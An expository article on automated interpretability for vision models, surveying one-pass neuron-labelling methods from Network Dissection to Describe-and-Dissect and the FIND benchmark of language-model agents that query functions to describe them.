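# Agents that run experiments on vision models: MAIA, its forerunners and its successors

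## Neurons in a vision model and what it means to describe one

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and returns numbers. A classifier returns a score for each kind of object it can name, and an object detector returns the position of each object along with a label. Interpretability research tries to explain how a network gets from the image to the numbers. In vision, much of that research describes in a few words what individual components of the network, called units or neurons, respond to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that detects table lamps in a network for classifying places, and another that detects bicycle wheels in a network for classifying objects. Since 2023, researchers have passed some of this work to AI agents that run their own experiments on a model before describing it. The central example is MAIA, an MIT system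 that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024).

### Units, layers and activations

A network is a stack of layers, each of which computes its numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional network, a unit is a small grid of weights that slides across the previous layer's output. At each position, it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The results form the unit's activation map, a coarse grid with high numbers where the unit's pattern occurs in the image and low numbers elsewhere. In the last layers, this grid may be only seven by seven.

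Researchers often reduce a unit's map to one number per image, the unit's activation, but they calculate it in different ways. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, average the map over all positions, while MAIA's code takes the maximum. A unit that responds strongly to a tiny object in one corner therefore scores high under MAIA's rule and low under the average.

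The patterns a unit responds to are a by-product of training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them over many images to improve the network's outputs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying the units of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier. They found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers and for things like floppy ears and wheels in the later ones. They traced a dog-head detector back to detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. They also report that many of their colleagues doubt such tidy interpretations.

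A few subject models (the models under study) come up again and again:

- ResNet is a family of convolutional classifiers. The usual version, ResNet-152, sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs.
- The Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and lets its layers combine information between them. Its units give one number per patch.
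- DINO is a Vision Transformer that learned from images without any labels.
- CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, so that a picture and a matching text receive similar numbers. Its image half exists in a ResNet version and a ViT version.
- YOLO is a family of object detectors, which locate things in a scene as well as naming them.

### What the exemplars leave open

Take an invented unit in a late layer of a classifier. It responds to bow ties, but the researcher who wants to describe it does not know that and has only its number. The usual first step is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and keep the images at the top. These are the unit's exemplars. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), the paper behind the labelling method MILAN, defines the exemplar set of a unit *f* as

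E = { x : f(x) > η },

that is, all inputs *x* on which the activation exceeds a threshold η. Since the set of all possible images is far too large to search, the paper keeps 15 images per unit, and MAIA does the same. Software then enlarges the activation map to the size of the photograph and darkens everything below a cut-off, so that only the regions with the strongest response stay visible. Bau and colleagues put the cut-off where a unit exceeds it at just 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset.

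Suppose the photographs came from a collection with many pet portraits and hardly any weddings. All 15 exemplars show a dog in a bow tie, and the bright region sits around the neck. The region narrows down what the unit might be responding to, but it is coarse enough to include chin and fur. Parts of the picture outside the region may also matter, because a unit deep in the network draws on a much wider area than the bright region covers. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows a real unit that would look like a grass detector to someone who saw only its bright regions, but it activates on grass only when animals are nearby.

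At least three descriptions fit the exemplars of the invented unit. They differ in what they predict for images that the exemplars do not include:

| Image | If the unit responds to bow ties | If it responds to dogs | If it responds only to dogs in bow ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a bow tie | high | high | high |
| Dog in a plain collar | low | high | low |
| Child in a bow tie | high | low | low |

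Every exemplar belongs to the top row, where the three columns agree, so more exemplars would not help choose between the columns. The rest of the dataset includes many dogs in plain collars, and their low activations rule out "dog". But if it includes no children in bow ties, it cannot distinguish "bow tie" from "dog in a bow tie".

Real units are ambiguous in the same way. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows units in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) whose top photographs may not show what actually activates them, under captions such as "Baseball—or stripes?" and "Animal faces—or snouts?". Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of dog eyes, which nearly always appear with a dog's face. The top examples also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in a language model whose top sentences formed a clear pattern within each dataset, but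 a different pattern in different datasets. If the bow-tie unit had been tested on a collection of wedding photographs, its top images would have shown grooms.

### Changing one thing in the image

The way out is to make the missing images. Start with an exemplar *x*, the dog in a bow tie, and produce a copy *x′* in which one thing differs. The quantity of interest is the change in activation,

Δ = f(x′) − f(x).

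Replacing the bow tie with a plain collar makes the invented unit's activation collapse, while replacing the dog with a child and keeping the tie barely changes it. These results fill in the two lower rows of the table, and only the "bow ties" column matches them.

A description of a neuron can be correlational or interventional. A correlational description summarises which images in a fixed set go with high activations. An interventional description is a claim, tested by experiment, about how the activation changes when someone alters one property of an image and keeps the rest the same. Both may use the same words, such as "bow ties", but they rest on different evidence and differ in how confidently they can be applied to new images.

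Until recently such images were laborious to make. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors by rotating photographs and drawing artificial curves, but this approach is much harder to use for dogs. Two kinds of generative model have since made the job easier. A text-to-image model produces a new picture from a written prompt, such as "a child wearing a red bow tie"; MAIA uses one called Stable Diffusion. An image-editing model alters an existing picture according to an instruction, which suits controlled comparisons because most of the scene should stay the same. However, Rott Shaham and colleagues report that their editing and generation models sometimes failed to follow the instructions. If the editor also darkens the background while removing the tie, Δ measures both changes.

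MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a real unit in its account of MAIA that is similar to the invented one. The unit's exemplars show people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks, so it might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. Adding a bow tie to an image of a face raised the unit's activation. That result favours neckwear, but addressing the other candidates took further tests, and we can never know that a list of candidates is complete. The unit could still be responding to any dark symmetrical shape below a chin.

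Feature visualisation is an older way to find what causes a unit to activate. An algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether such images help people understand these causes. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, covered a different spot with a plain square in each of two copies, and asked 323 online participants which copy still activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people with no reference images got 60 per cent right. Those who first saw the optimised images reached 68 per cent, and those who saw ordinary exemplars or other alternatives reached 66 to 67. The optimised images therefore helped about as much as the photographs, by a few points. A single optimised image can also mislead.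 *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) retells the case of a neuron that responds to images of random static, for which the "optimal" input may be a plain grey square.

Changing the image shows what activates a unit, but to learn what the unit does for the rest of the network, a researcher has to change the unit itself. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish the concepts a model encodes from the concepts it uses. They sampled 300 of the highest-scoring explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the test phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered half of the phrases that made the neurons fire. The researchers then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. For a neuron said to represent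 years, they could prompt the model to complete a sentence about the year after a given date, replace the neuron's activation with its value for another date, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. A unit can therefore have a good description and still not affect the model's answer.

### Units with more than one meaning

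Some units have no single description. *Feature Visualization* reported one in GoogLeNet that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Three years later, Olah and colleagues described the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and were firm that no subtle shared property connects them. Such units are called polysemantic. They are hard to describe from exemplars, because the 15 top images may all show only one of the things the unit responds to. If the invented unit had also responded, somewhat less strongly, to windmills, the pet portraits would have kept windmills out of its top images.

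One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may store more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. On this view, researchers need to describe combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-scale network trained to find such combinations. As *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, an encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given image, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, with activations and exemplars like any unit. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied the technique to a later version of DINO and to image generators.

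Studying sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons does not remove the need for experiments. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses to test under controlled conditions, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still considers it hard to establish exactly what a visual feature means. Individual neurons are not an arbitrary choice either. When Bau and colleagues scrambled the 256 units of one layer into random combinations, the network kept its accuracy, but the number of distinct concepts they could match to a unit fell by 80 per cent.

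### Why anyone wants the descriptions

Suppose the classifier tells terriers from other dogs partly by the bow-tie unit, because the terriers in its training photographs happened to be the ones wearing bow ties. The bow tie is then a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data without causing it, and the classifier will do worse on terriers without ties. Researchers also use the term attribute reliance when a model's score for an object depends on some other property of the picture, such as colour, setting or the gender of the person in it. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, found that CLIP recognises teachers by the classroom behind them, and that a YOLO model for self-driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Testing the models only on teachers in classrooms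 and pedestrians at crosswalks would not reveal either problem.

Descriptions of units help an auditor choose which ones to inspect. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used them to search for face-sensitive units in networks trained on images with blurred faces, and found some. The same paper repaired a classifier that had learned to rely on text printed in the images, by deleting the units that responded to text. Such a repair depends on accurate descriptions, because deleting a mislabeled unit can remove something the classifier needs.

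The obstacle is the amount of labour. The paper collected descriptions from three people for each of 3,904 units in a single ResNet-152, and those people only looked at exemplars. Editing images for every unit would multiply the work, but agents can do it instead. A vision-language model accepts images along with text and replies in text. An agent is a language or vision-language model that has a goal and a set of tools it can call, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, and that picks each step based on the result of the last. An agent used to explain another network is an interpretability agent, and the pretrained model that does its reasoning is its backbone. MAIA's backbone is GPT-4V, from OpenAI. For the bow-tie unit, such an agent would retrieve the 15 dog images, request an image of a child in a bow tie, and check the unit's activation.

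## Labelling a neuron in one pass, 2017 to 2024

Before agents ran experiments on units, researchers labelled units from recorded activations. A one-pass method runs a fixed set of images through the subject model, records the unit's activations and outputs the label that fits them best. Seven such methods appeared between 2017 and 2024: Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and Linear Explanations.

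Most of these methods search a fixed vocabulary. Each label is an entry from a supplied list of concepts, or a combination of entries, so the methods can't name anything missing from the list. MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect instead use a model that writes free text, which removes this limit, but their labels inherit that model's mistakes.

### Matching units to labelled pixels

Network Dissection treats each unit as though it outlines one kind of thing in a picture. To score the outlines, Bau and colleagues merged existing image collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Its labels include 584 objects, 468 scenes and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

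The software sets the unit's threshold *T* at the 0.5 per cent cut-off described earlier and marks the pixels of each enlarged activation map at or above it. This gives a mask *M* for each image. For every concept *c*, Broden already holds a mask *L* of the pixels that people labelled with it. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels that both masks share, and the denominator counts the pixels in either mask. The sums run over all images that have labels of the concept's type. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit is considered a detector for that concept. If several concepts pass, the unit is labelled with the one with the highest IoU.

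Suppose the bow-tie unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels across the dataset. People labelled 10,000 pixels as "dog", and the mask covers 800 of them, so the IoU for "dog" is 800 / 10,200, or 0.08. They labelled 1,500 pixels as "bow tie", and the mask covers 500 of them, so the IoU for "bow tie" is 500 / 2,000, or 0.25. The method outputs "bow tie". If "bow tie" had not been on the list, the method would have labelled the same unit a dog detector, with a passing score.

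Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, to recognise places and asked online raters to judge the automatic labels for its units. Raters saw 15 exemplars with the active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 per cent of the labels that people had written. Broden had too few words for the simple shapes and textures of the early layers. In one case the method chose "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

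### Formulas instead of single words

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the masks and the IoU score but let the label be a logical formula built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so the software uses beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with one more concept in every allowed way, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

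"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (2020) tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Because the search can always keep a shorter formula, the score was very unlikely to fall, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the longer labels are better. Individual cases are more informative. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same unit included pitches, courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and reached 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

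Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69 per cent had learned some meaningful combination and 31 per cent were polysemantic. Some meaningful units had formulas that looked like nonsense. For example, a unit for vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

Beam search can miss the best formula, because that formula may begin with a concept that scores badly alone. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search with a method that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, though it still searches the same kind of list.

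INVERT, introduced by Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, requires only a list of the concepts in each image, which is much easier to collect than pixel masks. Its score, called AUC, is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A standard significance test shows whether a match could be luck. AUC also favours narrow labels. For one ResNet-18 unit, the best three-concept formula was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96, but it covered only 0.3 per cent of the images. Requiring a label to cover at least 1 per cent produced a broader formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. On the output units of ResNet-18, where the correct label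 is the class name, INVERT was right for 73.2 per cent and Network Dissection for 19.2 per cent. The two methods performed about equally well on two networks that outline objects. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate textual explanations of neurons, describes INVERT's search as similar to that of Compositional Explanations.

### Matching units to words with CLIP

With CLIP-Dissect, nobody has to label any images at all. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP's ability to match pictures with texts instead. The user supplies any set of images and any list of words; the default is the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP turns image *i* into a vector *I* and word *j* into a vector *T*, and their product

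P(i, j) = I(i) · T(j)

measures how well the word suits the image. The result is a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each word. The column for "bow tie" holds high numbers wherever CLIP finds something like a bow tie. The unit has a column of its own, namely its average activation on each of the same images. The label is the word whose column best matches the unit's.

How to compare two columns turned out to matter a great deal. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng settled on a function they call SoftWPMI:

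score(t) = Σ log[1 + p(x ∈ B) · (p(t | x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

Here *B* is the set of images that represent the unit's concept. Its exact boundary is unknown, so *p(x ∈ B)*, the probability that image *x* belongs to it, falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth. It is zero for all other images, which therefore add nothing to the sum. The term *p(t | x)* is the probability that CLIP assigns to word *t* on image *x*. The last term, with λ set to 1, lowers the score of words that fit many units in the same layer, such as very general words.

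SoftWPMI found the correct name for an average of 77 per cent of a ResNet-50 classifier's output units across four image sets, using the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary. Cosine similarity found it for 10 per cent. SoftWPMI reached 95 per cent with ImageNet images. This test was easy because the vocabulary always contained the exact answer. Hidden units have no known answer, so two evaluators compared 500 labels with the ten images that activated each unit most, scoring a match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. The average score was 0.655.

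The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN, more than four hours for Network Dissection and more than 14 hours for Compositional Explanations.

CLIP-Dissect could correctly label some units whose concepts were missing from its images. Using CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units. It also named two heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. But CLIP's similarity scores can also produce misleading labels. The method labelled one early unit "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. It doesn't use where in the picture a unit activates, which might have helped in such cases.

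Two years later Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, replaced the single word with a weighted sum, such as

s(x) = w₁ · P(dog | x) + w₂ · P(pet | x),

where *s(x)* predicts the unit's activation on image *x*. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. An algorithm fits the weights to the unit's activations on a whole set of training images, then builds a short list by adding one concept at a time, up to ten, until another no longer improves the prediction enough. One unit in ResNet-50 came out with large weights on "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled", but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals.

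The explanation predicts an activation for every image, so it can be scored on new images by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Oikarinen and Weng did this scoring with a different SigLIP model from the one used to produce the explanation, so that the two models would be less likely to make the same mistakes. For a second score, they replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. On that score, their explanations did more than three times as well as those from the existing methods they tested.

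### Labels in free text

MILAN learned to describe units from descriptions written by people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at a unit's 15 exemplars with the active regions highlighted and described in one sentence what those regions showed. The dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, covers about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three descriptions for each unit. Four of the networks are versions of AlexNet and ResNet-152 trained on objects or on places, two are versions of BigGAN, which generates images, and one is DINO.

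From these sentences, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* trains two models. A captioning model estimates *p(d | E)*, the probability that a person who saw the exemplars *E* would write the description *d*. It takes features from each of the 15 images, weighted towards the highlighted regions, and writes a caption word by word. A small language model, which sees only the text of the annotations, estimates *p(d)*, the probability that a person would write *d* for any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

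MILAN(f) = argmax over d of [ log p(d | E) − log p(d) ]

The subtraction penalises descriptions that fit almost any unit. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 for the bow-tie unit's exemplars and "dogs wearing bow ties" 0.02. If people write "animals" for 5 per cent of all units and the longer phrase for 0.1 per cent, "animals" is twice as likely as usual and the longer phrase twenty times as likely, so the longer phrase scores higher.

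Subtracting all of log *p(d)* produced clumsy sentences, because it also penalised words like "the". The researchers therefore multiplied log *p(d)* by 0.2 and searched only the captioning model's 50 most probable captions. With that weight, "animals" would score highest in the invented example. This may be one reason why MILAN's descriptions are short, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5 for the human ones. In the CLIP-Dissect paper, Oikarinen and Weng also complained that MILAN's descriptions were often too generic.

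To test MILAN on an unseen network, the researchers left one network out of the training data and compared MILAN's output with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and Compositional Explanations no more than 0.03. BERTScore tends to give low scores to formulas like those from Compositional Explanations because they don't read like a person's sentence. The human descriptions are also noisy, with agreement between annotators of only 0.17 to 0.27. MILAN's mistakes included calling brass instruments "noodle dishes" and describing a crowd of spectators as "athletes".

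**Auditing.** The researchers then used the labels to check whether blurring faces in the training images stops a classifier from learning about faces. They compared 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces to the same 12 designs trained on the ordinary version. MILAN described the units of both groups, and the researchers inspected by hand every unit whose description mentioned a face, head, nose, eyes or mouth. They counted 213 face units in the classifiers trained on ordinary images and 142 in those trained on blurred faces, a reduction of only a third. Some of the remaining units appeared to prefer women's faces or Asian faces, though not exclusively. The researchers judged these preferences from exemplars, which may have had something else in common.

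The repair experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 pictures each. Half of the pictures had the correct class name printed in the top-left corner, so the network could learn to classify pictures by reading the text. It correctly classified 58.8 per cent of test pictures printed with random class names, compared with 69.9 per cent of pictures without misleading text.

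MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers removed each of these units individually to measure how much the classifier needed it on ordinary validation pictures, then deleted them cumulatively, starting with the least needed. Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, a little under half of the gap. When they ranked all units the same way, regardless of label, the gain was less than one point, so the labels helped find the harmful units. However, they chose to stop at 13 based on results on the misleading test pictures, which someone repairing a real classifier may not have. Using only the validation pictures, they would have stopped at eight units and gained 3.1 points.

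*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which combines three existing models to describe a unit in free text, without training a new one. BLIP, a captioning model, describes the images that most activate the unit, along with crops of their active regions. GPT-3.5 reads the captions and proposes five candidate descriptions of what they share. Stable Diffusion then generates ten images for each candidate, and the software ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the unit. The method picks the description whose images rank high and closely resemble the unit's original top images. Crowd workers chose its descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the best earlier method. It is only partly a one-pass method, because it generates new images to test its candidate descriptions.

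### The objection: few inputs and no experiments

The seven methods differ in how much of a unit's behaviour decides the label, and in whether anyone makes new images to test it:

| Method | Label | Activations that decide it | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | one listed concept | top 0.5% of positions | none |
| Compositional Explanations | formula of listed concepts | top 0.5% of positions | none |
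| INVERT | formula of listed concepts | ranking of all images | none |
| CLIP-Dissect | one listed word | top 100 images | none |
| Linear Explanations | weighted sum of listed concepts | all training images | none |
| MILAN | free text | top 15 images | none |
| Describe-and-Dissect | free text | top images and crops | 50, in one round |

In a 2024 paper, Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect is missed by looking only at the images that activate it most. They switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 by setting its activation to zero, and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then added up the sizes of these changes and calculated the share that came from the images with the highest activations. The top 15 images, which are all that MILAN uses, accounted for 0.258 per cent of a unit's total effect on average.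 The top 100 accounted for about 1.5 per cent, and the top tenth of the dataset for 31 per cent. Each of the top 15 images mattered roughly nine times as much as an average image, so it is reasonable to look at them first, but they are too few to represent what the unit does.

A neuron may also respond to different things at lower activations than at its highest. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from further down the ranking for the CLIP-Dissect paper, the labels matched the top 0.1 per cent of images well, but many images in the top 1 and 5 per cent showed different things. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, raised the same problem with labels written as logical formulas, and extended the method to several ranges of activation.

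Using every image, as INVERT and Linear Explanations do, addresses that complaint but doesn't test the label by intervention. The bow-tie unit would still be ambiguous in a dataset where only dogs wear bow ties, whatever the scoring rule. Mu and Andreas warned against relying too heavily on their formulas "as causal proof that a model is encoding a concept". They ran some interventions by hand. One unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water in a picture blue, several classifiers' predictions changed to "grotto". But these interventions tested the classifiers' predictions on selected examples and were not part of the labelling. MILAN's editing experiment likewise showed that a group of units affected the classifier's accuracy, but it didn't check each description.

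Describe-and-Dissect comes closest to an experiment, since it tests whether new pictures of each candidate label activate the unit. But all five candidates come from captions of the top images. For the bow-tie unit, every caption would mention a dog, and the candidates might be "dogs wearing bow ties", "portraits of dogs" and "pets in costume". Stable Diffusion would then draw 50 pictures of pets. A picture of a child in a bow tie, which would show whether the unit needs a dog to respond, would probably not be among them, because the method stops after one round and doesn't use the results to propose a sixth candidate.

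## The first agents that query a system to explain it, 2023

In 2023, a team from MIT and Northeastern University built a language model agent that tests an explanation, revises it and tests it again, which the one-pass methods did not do. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) calls this an Automated Interpretability Agent, or AIA. It could not handle images. It explained small systems that take in numbers or words, which the researchers had built themselves so that they could check each description against the truth. The collection of systems is also called FIND, short for Function Interpretation and Description.

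### A language model with one command

The agent was an ordinary language model with no extra training for the job. It received a short prompt explaining that a file contained a function *f*, which it could only call on inputs of its choice. Researchers call such a system, which can be run but not inspected, a black box. No person took part in the run. The model wrote a command with one or more inputs, a program ran the function, and the outputs appeared in the conversation. The model then either sent more inputs or ended the run by writing its final description.

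For numeric functions, the prompt also warned that the output might be noisy and that *f* might combine several operations or behave differently within some interval. The agent had to report the bounds of any such interval, describe the function in words and write Python code that approximated it.

Schwettmann and colleagues tried four backbones: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and a smaller and a larger version of Llama-2 from Meta.

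### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the true description of a real neuron, so it is hard to say whether an agent has found it. Earlier studies had tested their methods on a few artificial cases, 19 in one and 54 in another. FIND has 2,275:

| Type | Number | Simple example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | absolute value of *x* | absolute value of *x*, but random values in one interval |
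| String | 1,000 | reverse: "apple" becomes "elppa" | reverse, then replace *a* with *b*: "elppb" |
| Entity | 200 | responds to winter sports | responds to winter sports or to plants |
| Relation | 75 | country to capital | country to capital, but "undefined" for Asia |

**Numeric functions** include straight lines, square roots and waves, with randomly chosen scales and shifts. The researchers complicated them in four ways, each applied to 15 per cent of the functions. They added or multiplied two functions, added random noise, replaced a function with a small neural network trained to imitate it, or corrupted part of the function's domain. To corrupt a function, they replaced its values inside or outside an interval with random numbers very close to the function's mean. The interval was either 5 to 20 units long or everything beyond some point. The agent can test values from −128 to 128,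 so it can easily miss a short corrupted stretch.

**String functions** change a piece of text, and 70 per cent of them chain simpler operations together.

**Entity functions** imitate a neuron that responds to one concept. Behind each is Vicuna, an open chatbot built on an earlier Llama model, with an instruction to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if not. The output is not the answer itself but

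s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where *p₁* and *p₀* are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the answers 1 and 0. The agent therefore sees a number between 0 and 1 for each word, much like an activation. There are 140 such functions, and another 60 respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic unit does. To check that Vicuna did its part, the researchers had people list ten related words per concept. These averaged 0.85, and unrelated words averaged 0.08. Some concepts were much less clear-cut. The related words for "hiking" averaged only 0.38, and unrelated words averaged 0.46 for "art", so the known answer is not always an exact account of what the function does.

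**Relation functions** also run on Vicuna and use facts about the world to turn one word into another, such as a gemstone into its colour. Each of the 25 relations has a clean version and two corrupted ones that return "undefined" for a group of inputs. The groups include countries in Asia, red gemstones and, for a function that gives a politician's party, women. The corrupted versions are meant to resemble a model that works worse on part of its data because of bias in its training set.

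### How the descriptions were scored

For numeric functions, the researchers ran the agent's code *g* next to the true function *f* and computed

error = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

for *x* between −128 and 128, where E stands for the average. An error below 0.1 counted as a success. For string functions, the code's outputs had to match the true outputs exactly on ten test inputs.

The simplest way to grade an agent's description in words is to have a language model judge whether it agrees with the true description. When the researchers tried this, GPT-4 treated "road transportation" and "transportation" as the same answer, so they used what they call unit tests instead. In each test, the judge reads only the agent's description and picks which of three input–output pairs fits it. One pair comes from the true function and two come from other functions of the same type. For "maps countries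 to capitals", the judge should pick Germany and Berlin over Germany and Europe. Each function has ten such tests, and guessing gives 33 per cent. For entity functions, the judge sees three words without outputs.

The judge was a version of Vicuna that the researchers had trained for this task, since GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI might withdraw the version they used. Given the correct descriptions, it passed between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of the tests. These scores probably overstate its accuracy, because its training examples came from the same functions. More reassuringly, when crowd workers took the same tests on GPT-4's descriptions of 25 entity and 25 relation functions, their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.9 for both types.

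### One function, query by query

One of the numeric functions was

f(x) = −4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2.

The tanh function is a smooth step from −1 to 1. Here it makes *f* stay at 9.7 for low values of *x*, fall steeply around *x* = 5.7 and stay at 0.7 for higher values.

GPT-4 first tried −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129, of which −129 and 129 lie just outside the allowed range. The outputs were 9.7 for the first three (9.69995 at 0) and 0.7 for the other two. It then got 9.7 at −110, −100 and −50, and 0.7 at 50, 100 and 110. It correctly concluded that the output changed somewhere between −50 and 50, and requested every whole number in that range. The outputs included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

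At this point GPT-4 had the location of the drop. But its description placed the drop between −6 and 0, and its code did the same:

| x | True output | Output of GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| −3 | 9.7 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.7 |

GPT-4 also reported some noise in the drop, though the formula contains none. More sampling would not have helped, because GPT-4 had already received an output of 8.05 for an input of 5. It needed to compare its code with the outputs it had, but it finished without doing so.

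Code with this kind of mistake can still count as a success under the scoring rule. The code is badly wrong on only about 12 of the 256 units of the range, and its error by the formula above is about 0.04, well within the limit.

GPT-4 followed the same procedure on an entity function for road transport, which is closer to a neuron. It started with "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". "Car" scored 0.98 and the rest almost zero. In the next batch, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost zero, which suggested transport. GPT-4 then tried "bus", which scored 0.98, "train", which scored 0.13, and "boat", which scored almost zero. In the last batch, "motorcycle" scored 0.95, "scooter" 0.54, and "helicopter" and "submarine" almost zero. GPT-4 described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles. That description excludes boats and aircraft but wrongly includes trains,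 whose low score was the clue that the concept was road transport.

### Results by function type and backbone

The table gives the agents' scores in per cent when they chose all of their own inputs:

| Backbone | Numeric, code | String, code | String, description | Entity, description | Relation, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, smaller | 0 | 0 | 33 | 34 | 46 |
| Llama-2, larger | 1 | 1 | 33 | 34 | 47 |
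| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 13 | 66 | 39 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 23 | 82 | 56 | 78 |

The Llama-2 agents often did no better than guessing, and in many cases they never ran the function. For an entity function about journalism, Llama-2 invented the outputs, including 0.8 for "dog", and concluded that the function responded to physical objects. On average, each Llama-2 agent queried the function 1.4 times before answering, compared with 2.1 times for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 times for GPT-4, although each query could include many inputs.

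GPT-4 scores 23 per cent on string functions when judged by its code and 82 per cent when judged by its description, because code has to reproduce every letter, while a rough description is often enough to pick the right pair out of three.

Schwettmann and colleagues estimate that the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Numeric and string functions make up 2,000 of the 2,275, so any overall average mostly reflects arithmetic and text manipulation. GPT-4's 56 per cent on entity functions is more relevant to labelling neurons.

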